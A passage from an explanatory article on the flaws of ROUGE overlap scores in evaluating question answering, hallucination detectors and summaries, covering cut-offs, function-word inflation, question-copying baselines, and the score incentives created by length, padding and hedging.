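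Long-form answers fall somewhere between the two cases. A reader can learn a good deal from an explanation with nine correct points out of ten, but less from a sum with one wrong digit. It matters which point is wrong, though. The reversed ice answer has only two wrong words, but the explanation depends on them.

### Cut-offs

Some researchers want the convenience of an overlap score and also a count of right and wrong answers, so they mark an answer correct if its score reaches a chosen cut-off.

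Ghoshal and Al-Bustami's pass mark for replies on Change My View, a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.27, is one such cut-off. It would pass the reversed and vague ice answers and fail the correct paraphrase. It has the weaknesses of both approaches, because the score gives credit for the wrong things and the cut-off hides how much credit each answer got.

Ghoshal and Al-Bustami's main conclusion on this task depends on the rule. When the models first made a plan and searched the web, GPT-4o-mini fell from 75% to 50% and GPT-4o from 70% to 40%. Planning and searching may have made the replies worse. But one of their printed instructions asks the planning system for a succinct reply that names its web sources, and people arguing on Reddit don't usually write like that. The change of style could have pushed many replies below 0.27 without making them less persuasive.

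With a very short reference, a cut-off fails in the opposite direction. Suppose the reference is one word and the answer contains it. Then there is one match, and for an answer of *c* words

$$F_1 = \frac{2}{c+1}$$

When the reference is one word and the cut-off is 0.3, a five-word answer containing that word passes (0.33) and a six-word answer containing it fails (0.29). A cut-off of 0.5 allows three words at most. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) describes a model that was asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and replied "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference was "1813" and the reply has twelve words, so its F1 is 2/13, or 0.15, and it fails. Another reply gave the number of episodes in a season of *Grey's Anatomy* as "23 episodes" where the reference was "24 episodes". Half its words match, so it scores 0.5 and passes at 0.3.

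A single ROUGE cut-off can't work for both one-word and paragraph-length references. It fails correct full-sentence answers when the reference is one word, and it can pass an answer with the right vocabulary but the wrong explanation when the reference is a paragraph.

### Cut-offs as ground truth for detecting hallucinations

These problems have mattered most in research on *hallucinations*, false statements that a language model presents as fact. Many researchers have proposed detectors that use the model's own behaviour to estimate how likely an answer is to be false. Some measure how improbable the answer's words were according to the model. Others sample several answers to the same question from the model and check how much they differ.

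To test a hallucination detector, researchers need to know which answers are wrong. Reading thousands of answers takes a lot of work, so many researchers use an overlap score to label them instead. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) lists four papers from 2024 that used ROUGE-L in this way, with cut-offs of 0.3 or 0.5. Sources disagree about the cut-off in an influential 2023 study by Kuhn and colleagues. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) gives it as 0.3, and Santilli and colleagues list it as 0.5.

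The standard measure of a detector is AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen correct answer a lower risk score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. But if the labels come from ROUGE-L, "wrong" means "low overlap with the reference", so a detector can score well by predicting low overlap.

*The Illusion of Progress* measured how much difference this makes. The researchers had two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answer about 11,600 questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SQuAD. The prompt asked for answers as brief as possible, and included five sample questions with short answers in one condition and none in the other. The researchers then labelled every answer twice, once by ROUGE-L F1 with a cut-off of 0.3 and once by having GPT-4o-mini judge it correct, incorrect or a refusal.

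On Natural Questions, Mistral's accuracy without sample answers was 7.8% when graded by ROUGE-L and 39.0% when graded by the judge. With five sample answers, its accuracy rose to 20.9% by ROUGE-L but fell slightly, to 35.8%, by the judge. The samples probably taught the model to answer in the same few words as the references, but a researcher using only ROUGE-L would have reported that they more than doubled its accuracy.

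The choice of labels also changed which detectors looked good. These are the AUROC figures for Mistral on Natural Questions, without sample answers:

| Detector | ROUGE-L labels | Model-judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| eRank (spread of the model's internal values) | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore (agreement between samples, from internal values) | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity (how improbable the model found its own words) | 0.852 | 0.584 |
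| Semantic entropy (how much sampled answers differ in meaning) | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Number of words in the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |

Semantic entropy moves from last to first among the four published methods. The method in the last row only rates longer answers as riskier, yet it beats every other method in the table under ROUGE-L labels.

The researchers also repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds length but no new claims. When they repeated the content four times, the detector's AUROC on Natural Questions rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

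The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 45.9%, is the fall in perplexity's AUROC from 0.852 to 0.584, divided by the lower number. Divided by the starting value, as most readers would expect, the drop is 31%. Results for Llama were milder. Averaged over the three datasets, semantic entropy and perplexity did very slightly better with the judge's labels than with ROUGE-L's.

Three people graded 200 of Mistral's answers to check the model judge. Their consensus agreed much better with the judge than with the ROUGE-L rule (0.723 against 0.142 on the paper's agreement measure). They agreed with only about 40% of the "wrong" grades that ROUGE-L had given. But the researchers had picked these answers from cases where the judge and ROUGE-L disagreed, so the sample exaggerates how often ROUGE-L is wrong overall.

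Another result in the same paper is more favorable to ROUGE. The researchers compared several scores, before applying any cut-off, with the judge's labels. Without sample answers, ROUGE-L separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.878 for Llama and 0.825 for Mistral, better than BERTScore, BLEU and two other automatic scores. So ROUGE-L does help distinguish right from wrong short answers, and much of the problem comes from the fixed cut-off.

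### Why the errors don't average out

Wrong labels would do less harm if they were random. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, work out what happens if each label is flipped with probability *p*:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}} = \text{AUROC}\,(1-2p) + p$$

The formula is exact when right and wrong answers are equally common. With one label in ten flipped, a detector that scores 0.80 would appear to score 0.74, and one that scores 0.70 would appear to score 0.66. Every score moves towards 0.5, and the detectors stay in the same order.

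ROUGE-L tends to mark long answers wrong even when they are correct. Many detectors also assign higher risk to long answers. Some do so by construction, because they use the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities and shrinks with each further token. The detector and the label then agree because both respond to length. Santilli and colleagues proved that any bias the two share will favour some methods over others, and found this effect across four datasets, four models and eight detection methods. Token and character counts did well as detectors when an overlap score supplied the labels, but came last when a model judge supplied them.

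This lets researchers choose a correctness rule that favours their method. Ielanskyi and colleagues looked for the rule that most favoured each detection method. Perplexity was among the top three methods in 12.5% of their comparisons when they averaged over several model judges, and in 44% under its most favourable rule. For answer length, also used as a detection method, the share rose from 31% to 56%. The team doesn't accuse anyone of doing this on purpose, and a researcher could accidentally get the same benefit by copying an earlier paper's cut-off.

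Santilli and colleagues compared the rules with human ratings of 450 answers and found that the best cut-off for ROUGE-L F1 varied with the dataset and with how wordy the model was. The overlap rule that agreed best with the human ratings was ROUGE-L *recall* with a cut-off of 1, which requires every word of the reference to appear in the answer in the right order. This is nearly the "contains the reference" rule from the start of this section. It ignores the answer's length, so it doesn't penalize full sentences, but a model could pass by listing several wrong answers along with the right one.

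Valjakka and colleagues ran the most thorough search for a cut-off. They had three small open models answer 300 questions, labelled all 900 answers by hand for false claims, and tried every ROUGE-L cut-off from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The best values for the three models were 0.06, 0.07 and 0.03, far below the customary 0.3 and 0.5. Even with these cut-offs, which were chosen using the human labels, agreement with those labels was 0.40 to 0.48 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two people who labelled the same 300 answers reached 0.81. The best cut-offs were so low that they mostly erred by passing answers with false claims, whereas the customary ones mostly erred by failing answers without any. On Llama's answers, the best cut-off passed 70 that contained something false and failed 15 that didn't.

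*CHORD* (2026), a paper on a new detector, uses a model judge for its labels and cites the re-evaluations as the reason. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) defends ROUGE-L when correct answers are short, arguing that it then works like a teacher who looks for keywords. The paper found ROUGE-L reliable on its own datasets but recommends other methods for long-form text. Nearly all of the evidence comes from questions with short references, so the size of the problem for paragraph-length answers is still unknown.

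Anyone using a model judge still has to decide what counts as right. Valjakka and colleagues tested the same judges with two instructions. The first was to count any claim that the reference did not support as a hallucination, and the second was to count only contradictions and false details. With the first instruction, GPT-5.4's agreement with the human labels on Mistral's answers was 0.02, hardly better than chance. It flagged 144 answers that people had accepted, many of which presumably added something true that the short reference left out. With the second, its agreement was 0.62. Claude Opus 4.7's agreement barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.71. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend averaging results over several judges and several wordings of the instruction, and found that using four judges roughly halved the random variation in a detector's measured performance.

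## Points for common words and for staying on topic

A pass mark of 0.27 or 0.3 would be easier to interpret if an irrelevant answer scored zero. It doesn't, because any two pieces of English share function words. Take this answer to a question about why cats purr:

> Cats purr when they are calm, but a cat in pain may purr too, so it is not always a good sign.

It has four words in common with the reference answer about ice ("when", "so", "it" and "is"), which gives a ROUGE-1 F1 of 8/38, or 0.211. The correct paraphrase about freezing water got 0.125.

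An answer on the right subject can also score points just for using the subject's vocabulary. "Water is a liquid that freezes into ice when it is cold" is true but doesn't explain why ice floats. Seven of its twelve words match, so it scores 0.500. Points for overlap that doesn't reflect correct content are called *inflation*.

ROUGE-2 removes much of this credit. The cat answer shares no word pair with the reference and scores 0. The sentence about cold water shares one, "when it", and scores 0.077.

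Krishna and colleagues found the same contrast in real text when they compared their system's answers to ELI5 questions with Wikipedia paragraphs. On average, 38.8% of the words in an answer also occurred in randomly chosen paragraphs, but only 3.9% of the word pairs did. For paragraphs retrieved for the question, the figures were 52.3% and 9.0%. Random paragraphs therefore had about three quarters as much single-word overlap with the answers as retrieved paragraphs, but less than half as much word-pair overlap.

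Some of the remaining pairs come from stock phrases. Phrases like "of the" and "it is" are common in all kinds of writing, while others are typical of a particular style. When Krishna and colleagues asked their system why almost all boats are white, its answer included "Edit: I forgot to mention", which Reddit users write when they revise a post. The model had no earlier version to revise, but the phrase would earn ROUGE-2 points against any reference that contains it. The medical answer that named the wrong gene gained points in a similar way.

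ROUGE-2 scores also fall in a narrow range. Fan and colleagues scored a baseline that looked up the most similar question in the training data and returned its answer unchanged. It got 16.7 on ROUGE-1 and 2.3 on ROUGE-2, which is 58% and 43% of their best trained system's scores of 28.9 and 5.4. Like ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 wrongly ranked the extractive system below the best trained system, giving it only 3.1 even though its answers were accurate about twice as often.

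### Copying the question

In 2021 Krishna and colleagues tested how well a system could score from these points without trying to answer the question. They submitted two kinds of worthless answer to ELI5. The first was the question, which has the right topic words, copied five times because longer outputs tend to score higher on ROUGE-L. The second, which has the right style, was an answer to a random question from the training data.

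They also scored human answers to see how high a good answer could score. The validation questions have an average of 12 human answers each. A system's score is its best match with any of them, while a human answer can only be compared with the others.

| Answer | Word-level F1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Question copied five times | 16.6 | 20.0 |
| Random training answer | 17.8 | 16.2 |
| RAG | 17.2 | 16.1 |
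| BART with a passage search | 18.8 | 18.5 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 25.6 | 24.4 |
| Longest human answer | 26.7 | 21.2 |
| Human answer that best matches another | 29.5 | 26.2 |

On ROUGE-L, copying the question beat two systems that other researchers had published as serious attempts at the task, and a random answer tied with one of them. (ROUGE-L could not exceed word-level F1 if both scores counted the same words, so the two columns must prepare the text differently. Only comparisons within a column are safe.)

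Copying the question raises the score for two reasons. The question contains the names of things that a good answer will discuss. And with five copies, the longest common subsequence can take one word from the first copy and another from the second, so the order of the words in the question hardly matters.

Trivial answers could beat some real systems on this benchmark, but not all of them. RAG and the other search-based system were weak entries. On the test set, plain BART, which does not use search, scored 20.6, compared with 16.9 for the copied question and 15.5 for a random answer.

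The highest scores in the table are more worrying for ROUGE-L. Krishna and colleagues' own system scored 24.4, higher than the longest human answer's 21.2. The researchers then showed volunteers a question with both answers in random order and asked which answered it better. In 203 ratings, people chose the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14%, and called the rest ties. In 86 ratings of factual correctness, the human answer won 76% of the time and the system's 2%.

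The volunteers said that both answers were often fluent and similar in style, but that one eventually went off topic. Most of the volunteers were computer science graduate students who didn't know the subjects well, so the percentages for factual accuracy are only rough, but the margin is very wide.

Human answers score low partly because Reddit users can read the existing answers before they write and may prefer to add something new, which makes their answers less alike. This helps explain why a good answer can score 21.2, but it doesn't make the score more useful. On word-level F1, which is close to ROUGE-1, the longest human answer did score higher than the system, but only by 26.7 to 25.6.

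One of the paper's examples concerns how to shield electronics from solar flares. The human answer, which explains how to seal a metal container, scored 18.6. A random training answer about fast and slow lanes scored 19.4. The highest score, 24.8, went to a version of the system that had received irrelevant documents. Its answer repeatedly mentions how expensive the protection is.

### Random documents

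In another experiment, Krishna and colleagues tested their system, which was supposed to find relevant Wikipedia paragraphs and base its answer on them. When they replaced these paragraphs with random ones at test time and changed nothing else, ROUGE-L fell only from 24.42 to 24.20.

The volunteers, like ROUGE-L, found little difference. They preferred the answers written with real search results 40% of the time and those written with random paragraphs 33% of the time. When the researchers let the model choose its words more freely, the volunteers preferred the answers written with random paragraphs, 37% to 31%. ROUGE-L was right here, because the system was ignoring its documents and its answers were about equally good either way. The benchmark was at fault because it gave the system credit for finding the right pages and for its answers without checking whether the answers were based on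 those pages.

Krishna and colleagues suspected that the model was relying on answers memorized from its training data. Crowdworkers compared 300 validation questions with similar training questions and found at least one paraphrase for 81% of them. (The workers agreed only fairly well with each other, and a trained paraphrase detector found paraphrases for 43.6% of the whole validation set.) But memorized answers can't explain the whole score. The model scored 24.3 on ROUGE-L for questions with a paraphrase in the training data and 24.8 for those without. The second group had only 53 questions, so the difference means little, but if memorization explained the score, the first group should have scored much higher.

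Later models do use the documents they receive. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering*, gave GPT-3.5 and Alpaca relevant or random documents for 271 ELI5 questions. Relevant documents changed the answers more than random ones did. Human annotators found that a set of relevant documents supported 85% of GPT-3.5's sentences when the model had seen those documents and 22% when it hadn't. Chen and colleagues suggest that the 2021 system learned to ignore documents because the ones it saw in training were rarely relevant. Krishna and colleagues' finding about documents therefore applies to an older system, but their finding about the copied question concerns ROUGE-L and ELI5, so it holds whichever model writes the answers.

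### When the task leaves less room

How many points an answer gets for common words and for staying on topic depends on how much the task constrains a good answer. *ASQA* (2022) presents a dataset of ambiguous factual questions, such as who won the mayoral race in St. Petersburg, Florida, where the answer depends on the year. A good answer is a paragraph that covers the possible readings. Trained writers worked from the same guidelines and source material, so their answers resemble each other more than the Reddit answers in ELI5 do. Two human answers to the same question have an average ROUGE-L of 49.6 in ASQA and 16.9 in ELI5.

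On this dataset, repeating the question eight times scored 15.3, T5 language models scored between 33.5 and 43.0, and human answers scored 49.4. The gap between a worthless answer and a human one is about 34 points. On ELI5 the gap is about six points, even when the human answer is the one that best matches another human answer.

The T5 model that answered from memory is a better test than a repeated question of how high a fluent paragraph on the right topic can score, because nobody answers by repeating the question. It scored 33.5 on ROUGE-L, two thirds of the human score, but its answers contained only 10.3% of the short facts that the questions called for. With five retrieved passages, T5 supplied four times as many of the facts (41.0%), but its score rose by less than a third, to 43.0. Some of the first model's other sentences may have been correct background, so it may have deserved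 some of its 33.5 points. Still, *ASQA* warns that ROUGE-L may not separate fluent, similar-looking answers that carry different information, so the dataset comes with a separate count of the facts.

### Answers to the wrong question

For its random baseline, *RECOM* shuffles each model's answers among the questions to show how many points answers score without addressing their assigned question. The answers keep their length and style and lose only their connection to the question.

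The questions came from the forum AskReddit. The researchers told the models, which had 7 to 10 billion parameters, to answer in fewer than 50 words. They compared each answer with every direct reply to the question and used the score of its best match. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

| | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range across the five models | 22.2–25.1 | 5.4–7.2 | 16.7–21.8 |
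| Average of the five models | 23.5 | 6.2 | 19.0 |
| Same answers, wrong question | 15.2 | 1.5 | 12.3 |
| Wrong-question score as a share of the average | 65% | 24% | 65% |

An average answer would keep about two thirds of its ROUGE-1 score, but only about a quarter of its ROUGE-2 score, if it had been written for a different question. ROUGE-L does no better than ROUGE-1 here, because function words tend to appear in similar orders in many sentences.

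Every model beat the random baseline on every version of ROUGE, so an average over thousands of questions separates real answers from mismatched ones. The score is much less reliable for a single answer because scores vary widely between questions.

The comparison also doesn't show whether the points above the baseline come from correct content or from staying on topic, because shuffling removes both. An answer that discusses the right subject but gets everything wrong would still beat the baseline.

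ROUGE separated the five models far less well. *RECOM* measures gaps with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. The largest gap between two models on ROUGE-L was 0.40, which is small by the usual convention. Falcon3-10B leads on all three ROUGE scores in the results table, but according to the paper's text Qwen2.5-7B leads on ROUGE-2. These two models also wrote the shortest answers, averaging 15 and 12 words against 27 to 33 for the others, so their lead on ROUGE-L may be partly due to length.

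The small gaps may mean that ROUGE can't detect real differences in quality, or that the models are about equally good. *RECOM* has some evidence for the second explanation. Three model judges rated answers to 1,000 of the questions, and their scores for how well the answers reflected the replies hardly differed between models (the largest *d* was between 0.10 and 0.16). Their relevance scores did differ, but their ranking of the models followed the length of the answers.

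On a five-point relevance scale, the same judges gave real answers 4.1 to 4.6 on average and mismatched answers 1.2. Nobody has checked the judges against human ratings on this dataset, and five models of known and very different quality would make a better test. Most of the questions also ask for opinions, and the median reply has 17 words, so the percentages in the table may not apply to paragraph-length explanations.

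Scores that compare meaning need a baseline at least as much as ROUGE does. The five models had BERTScore F1 scores between 85.3 and 86.6 out of 100, only slightly above the average of 84.3 for mismatched answers. *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group, had no random baseline. It reported ROUGE-1 scores of 9.1 to 20.0 against a machine-written summary of the replies and more than 99% similarity on a measure of meaning, and concluded that the models were paraphrasing the human answers closely. They may have been, but a measure on which every model scores above 99% might give almost any two English texts a similar score.

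### Shared topic or shared information

The random baseline doesn't show how much of the remaining credit is for staying on topic and how much is for being correct. Deutsch and Roth (2021) tried to separate the two in *Understanding the Extent to which Content Quality Metrics Measure the Information Quality* by examining the matched words one by one. They used news summaries in which human annotators had already marked every phrase that expressed the same fact in two summaries.

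Deutsch and Roth found that, on average, 25% of ROUGE-1's matches fall inside phrases that express the same fact. If ROUGE-1 measured shared information, most of them should. The 25% is a generous estimate, because a word that occurs several times can be matched in several ways, and Deutsch and Roth chose the way that gave the highest figure. The share was 15% for BERTScore and 42% for QAEval, a metric that turns the reference into questions and looks for their answers in the candidate.

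Next they sorted the matches by type of word. In their example, "Gavin bounced on the trampoline" and "Gavin was jumping on the trampoline" share four words. Two of these, "on" and "the", are function words, and three, "Gavin", "the" and "trampoline", belong to noun phrases. Because "the" counts in both groups, the percentages add up to more than 100%.

| Type of match | 2008 news summaries | CNN/DailyMail summaries |
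|---|---|---|
| Topic words, such as nouns and names | 70.6% | 75.0% |
| Function words | 54.6% | 48.4% |
| Information (a verb together with its subject or object) | 2.2% | 6.7% |

More than half of the ROUGE-1 credit on the 2008 summaries came from function words, which is consistent with Lin's finding that removing them sometimes improved agreement with human judges. The figure for information is probably too low, because it counts only cases where the verb and its subject or object match word for word. By this measure, the two sentences about Gavin share no information, although they say nearly the same thing. The true share on the 2008 summaries is presumably between 2.2% and the 25% from the annotators' marks, and even at 25%, most of the score would come from something other than shared information.

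Topic words can still be useful for comparing systems. Deutsch and Roth computed ROUGE from noun phrases alone, which show a summary's topic but very little of what it claims. Across the 2008 systems, this score correlated at 0.79 with human judgments of quality, compared with 0.80 for full ROUGE. Systems that picked the right topics also tended to write better summaries, so a score that checked only the topic could rank them.

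That stops working once every system stays on topic. In the preprint of *Understanding the Extent to which Summarization Evaluation Metrics Measure the Information Quality* (2020), Deutsch and Roth compared an older summarisation model with a stronger, newer one. ROUGE-1 rose 7%, from 39.2 to 41.9. The score for nouns rose by about the same proportion, but the score for matching combinations of subject, verb and object rose 22%, from 5.8 to 7.1. In relative terms, the newer model had improved most at saying the same things as the reference, but the overall score barely reflected this because it came mostly from topic words and function words.

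## Length, padding and hedging

A longer answer can include more topic words and function words, which gives it more chances to match the reference, but it may also include more words that match nothing. Whether the extra words raise the score depends on the version of ROUGE and on how high the score already was.

### When extra words pay

Suppose an answer has *c* words, of which *m* match words in a reference of *r* words. The writer adds *k* words, and *j* of these match reference words not already matched. Recall goes from *m*/*r* to (*m* + *j*)/*r*, so it can never fall. Precision goes from *m*/*c* to (*m* + *j*)/(*c* + *k*), so it rises only if the added words match at a higher rate than the existing ones.

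F1 goes from 2*m*/(*c* + *r*) to 2(*m* + *j*)/(*c* + *k* + *r*). Comparing the two fractions shows that it rises exactly when

$$\frac{j}{k} > \frac{m}{c+r} = \frac{F_1}{2}$$

Added text therefore raises F1 if the share of its words that make new matches is more than half the current score.

The vague answer "Ice floats on water because of what happens to water when it freezes" has a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.552, so the break-even share of matching words is 0.276. Adding "so ice is what it is" raises the score because three of the six new words ("so", "ice" and "is") match unused words in the reference, a share of 0.50.

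| Score | Vague answer | With "so ice is what it is" |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 recall | 0.500 | 0.688 |
| ROUGE-1 precision | 0.615 | 0.579 |
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.552 | 0.629 |
| ROUGE-2 F1 | 0.222 | 0.364 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.483 | 0.571 |

Only precision falls. ROUGE-2 rises most, because the reference also continues with "so ice is" after "freezes". The new words explain nothing.

Adding words to an answer raises its F1 if they match the reference at a rate above half the current F1. Half of F1 is always less than precision, because it equals precision multiplied by *R*/(*R* + *P*), which is less than one. An answer therefore raises its F1 if it continues with new words that match as often as the earlier ones did.

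Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved a similar rule for programs that attach labels to documents, such as subject headings to medical articles. If the program has a reliable probability that each label is right, it maximizes F1 by attaching every label whose probability is at least half the best achievable F1. Because F1 can't exceed 1, the threshold is never above 0.5. They also proved that a program that can't tell which labels are right maximizes F1 by attaching all of them, which they considered undesirable.

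Like a program choosing labels, a writer has an incentive to include any word with a fair chance of appearing in the reference. The writer can't choose each word separately, though, because the words have to form sentences.

### Why padding is cheap in long answers

Two good explanations of the same thing can use quite different words, so F1 scores for long answers are usually low. A low score means a low break-even share, which is the fraction of added words or word pairs that must match the reference to keep the score from falling.

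| Answer | F1 | Share of added units that must match |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed ice answer, ROUGE-1 | 0.875 | 44% |
| Vague ice answer, ROUGE-1 | 0.552 | 28% |
| Best system of Fan and colleagues on ELI5, ROUGE-1 | 0.289 | 14% |
| Average model in *RECOM*, ROUGE-1 | 0.235 | 12% |
| Best system of Fan and colleagues on ELI5, ROUGE-2 | 0.054 | 3% |

The shares in the last three rows are rough because they use averages over many questions, while the rule applies to each answer separately. Adding a sentence to an ELI5 answer with a typical score would raise that score if more than one word in seven made a new match. Function words alone can be enough while the reference still has unmatched ones.

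The correct paraphrase about freezing water scored only 0.125, so its break-even share is one word in sixteen. If its writer adds the irrelevant sentence about why cats purr, four of that sentence's 22 words make new matches, and ROUGE-1 F1 rises by nearly ten points to 12/54, or 0.222.

The same sentence lowers the vague answer's score from 0.552 to 0.392, because that answer had already used "when" and "it". It lowers the reversed answer's score from 0.875 to 0.519.

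Padding can raise F1 only up to a point. Each new match raises the score, and with it the share of added words that must match to raise it further. Each match also uses up a reference word that later text can't match again. Eventually too few of the added words match, and F1 falls.

### Hedging

Padding adds text that carries no further correct content. Hedging adds other possible answers, in case one of them is right. Suppose a writer can't decide whether ice floats because water expands or because of trapped air. (Ice without bubbles floats too, so the second explanation is wrong.) The writer could pick one or give both:

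- "Ice floats because water expands when it freezes."
- "Ice floats because it traps bubbles of air."
- "Ice floats because water expands when it freezes, or because it traps bubbles of air."

| Answer | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion only | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.636 |
| Air bubbles only | 0.250 | 0.333 | 0.182 |
| Average if the writer tosses a coin | 0.375 | 0.500 | 0.409 |
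| Both | 0.500 | 0.516 | 0.483 |

Under recall, an answer that gives both explanations scores as high as the correct one. Under F1, hedging lowers the score, but by less than guessing does on average. Committing to one explanation raises the expected F1 only if the writer's chance of picking the right one is above about 55% for ROUGE-1 and 66% for ROUGE-2. The threshold is higher for ROUGE-2 because the wrong explanation shares so few word pairs with the reference.

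The incentive to add explanations is stronger for long answers, where scores are lower. Suppose half the words in a correct explanation would match the reference and none in a wrong one would. If an answer scores 0.289, another explanation is then worth adding when it has more than a 29% chance of being right. Wrong explanations usually match a few function words too, which lowers this threshold.

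An answer that gives two explanations can be honest, and when experts disagree it may be the best answer. But ROUGE gives it the same credit whether the writer was reporting real uncertainty or covering every possibility.

ROUGE also gives almost no credit for admitting ignorance. Ghoshal and Al-Bustami give an example instruction that tells the model, if it is unsure, to answer concisely or say "I don't know". Even if every word of "I don't know" matched, it could not reach their cut-off of 0.27 against a human reply of more than about 25 words. A model that followed the instruction would usually fail, while one that rambled on the subject might pass.

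### Summaries of different lengths

Summarisation researchers studied length before it became a concern for question answering. Until about 2015 they mostly compared summaries of equal length. Neural networks then began to write summaries of varying length, and researchers switched from recall to F1, arguing that F1 penalises long summaries.

Sun, Shapira and colleagues (2019), in *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?*, tested that argument on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They had four systems write summaries of different lengths. One copied the opening sentences, one picked sentences at random, one (TextRank) picked the sentences most central to the article, and one was a neural network. As the summaries grew longer, recall rose and precision fell. F1 climbed steeply until about 100 words, then declined slowly. ROUGE-2 followed the same pattern.

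F1 penalises long summaries, but only beyond a length that few systems reached. The 16 systems that Sun and colleagues compared wrote between 43 and 85 words on average, where F1 still rises with length. The F1 of the system that picked sentences at random rose from 0.245 at 43 words to 0.296 at 85, a gain of five points from length alone. Nine of the 16 systems scored within about two points of each other.

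To correct for this, Sun and colleagues divided each system's F1 by the F1 of random sentence selection at the same average length. A result of 1.35 means that the system did 35% better than random selection. They didn't simply divide by the number of words, because F1 doesn't rise in proportion to length. These three pairs of systems changed places:

| System | Average words | ROUGE-1 F1 | Random selection at that length | Ratio |
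|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three sentences of the article | 85 | 0.401 | 0.296 | 1.351 |
| Neural network that avoids repetition | 62 | 0.392 | 0.280 | 1.403 |
| TextRank, longer version | 71 | 0.363 | 0.288 | 1.259 |
| TextRank, shorter version | 50 | 0.345 | 0.259 | 1.331 |
| Neural sentence selection | 82 | 0.409 | 0.296 | 1.384 |
| The same, with sentences shortened | 43 | 0.362 | 0.245 | 1.473 |

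In each pair, the longer summaries score higher on F1 and the shorter ones score higher on the ratio. The first pair matters most, because many neural systems had failed to beat simply copying the first three sentences. In the last pair, shortening sentences seemed to do harm when judged by plain F1, but the shortening system ranked third of the 16 on the ratio. The top two systems were the same on both measures, with summaries of only 53 and 55 words. The rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.50 with F1 to about 0.21 with the ratio.

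Sun and colleagues point out that dividing by the random score can favor systems with short summaries, which can more easily beat random selection by a large percentage because the random score is lower. Subtracting the random score instead gives the same order in all three pairs, so these reversals don't depend on dividing.

### How much of the gain is earned

Comparing every system with random selection at its own length assumes that length deserves no credit, which is probably too strict because a longer summary often tells the reader more. In a small study, Sun and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate six systems' summaries of 60 articles on a seven-point scale. Average ratings for informativeness had a correlation of 0.96 with length.

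Sun and colleagues then had workers rate the opening sentences of articles, cut at four lengths. The average informativeness rating was 4.13 for summaries of about 38 words, 4.55 for 53 words, 4.94 for 75 and 5.22 for 93. Wordiness ratings showed no steady trend, so part of the rise in F1 over the same range must reflect real content. They concluded that human ratings also need adjusting for length.

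A better test would keep a summary's length but remove the relevant content. Guo and Vosoughi (2023), in *Length Does Matter*, did this for 14 automatic scores by shuffling summaries among articles and scoring each against the reference for a different article. They estimated how much each score would change if a summary rose 10 percentile points in length, with the lengths of the article and reference held fixed. The figures are in points out of 100, averaged over three summarisation models.

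| Score and dataset | Summaries with their own references | Shuffled summaries |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1, CNN/DailyMail | +0.72 | +0.46 |
| ROUGE-1, WikiHow | +1.43 | +0.86 |
| ROUGE-1, Reddit posts | +0.32 | +0.30 |
| ROUGE-2, CNN/DailyMail | +0.39 | +0.03 |
| ROUGE-2, WikiHow | +1.10 | +0.44 |
| ROUGE-2, Reddit posts | 0.00 | +0.02 |

When the summaries were shuffled so that they covered a different subject from their references, at least 60% of the effect of length on ROUGE-1 remained. For ROUGE-2, nearly all of the effect disappeared on news and more than half on WikiHow. Longer summaries gain ROUGE-1 points mostly from common words, whereas their ROUGE-2 gains depend much more on sharing a subject with the reference. BERTScore fell with length on all three shuffled datasets.

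Guo and Vosoughi also proposed a correction that estimates the score a summary would have received at the reference's length and moves the actual score part of the way towards it. They tested it on 14 summarisation systems that people had rated for coherence. Moving the scores a quarter of the way raised the agreement between automatic and human rankings by 0.1 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. Sun and colleagues' ratio lowered the agreement for five of the 14 scores.

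This is weaker support for the correction than it looks, because the researchers found the best fraction on the same data they used to measure the improvement. Coherence is also a poor test of whether a correction takes away points that a summary earned by including more facts.

### Cutting an answer short

Krishna and colleagues ran the most direct test on long-form answers, using their system's answers to ELI5 questions, which averaged 187 tokens. They cut every answer to a fixed fraction of its length and scored what was left. Then they repeated the shortened text until it was as long as the original, restoring the length but not the content.

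| Part of the answer kept | Average tokens kept | ROUGE-L, cut short | ROUGE-L, cut short and repeated to full length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tenth | 18 | 17.4 | 18.2 |
| First fifth | 37 | 20.8 | 21.1 |
| First half | 93 | 23.4 | 23.6 |
| First four fifths | 149 | 24.2 | 24.3 |
| All | 187 | 24.4 | 24.4 |

Length helps, since the whole answer scores seven points more than its first tenth. Repetition adds less than one point, because the first copy of a passage has already made most of the matches its words can make. An answer needs different words to gain much from length, but they don't have to be correct.

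The score also rises very unevenly as the answer gets longer. The first 18 tokens, usually too few for a full explanation, score 71% as high as the whole answer and already higher than the 16.1 that RAG got for its complete answers. The second half of the answer, 94 tokens long, adds only one point, so ROUGE-L would barely change whether those tokens contained the key step of the explanation or a serious error.

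Unlike the news summaries, the ELI5 answers were still gaining points at 187 tokens. Each ELI5 question has about 12 references, which are longer than news summaries, so a long answer probably has more words left to match.

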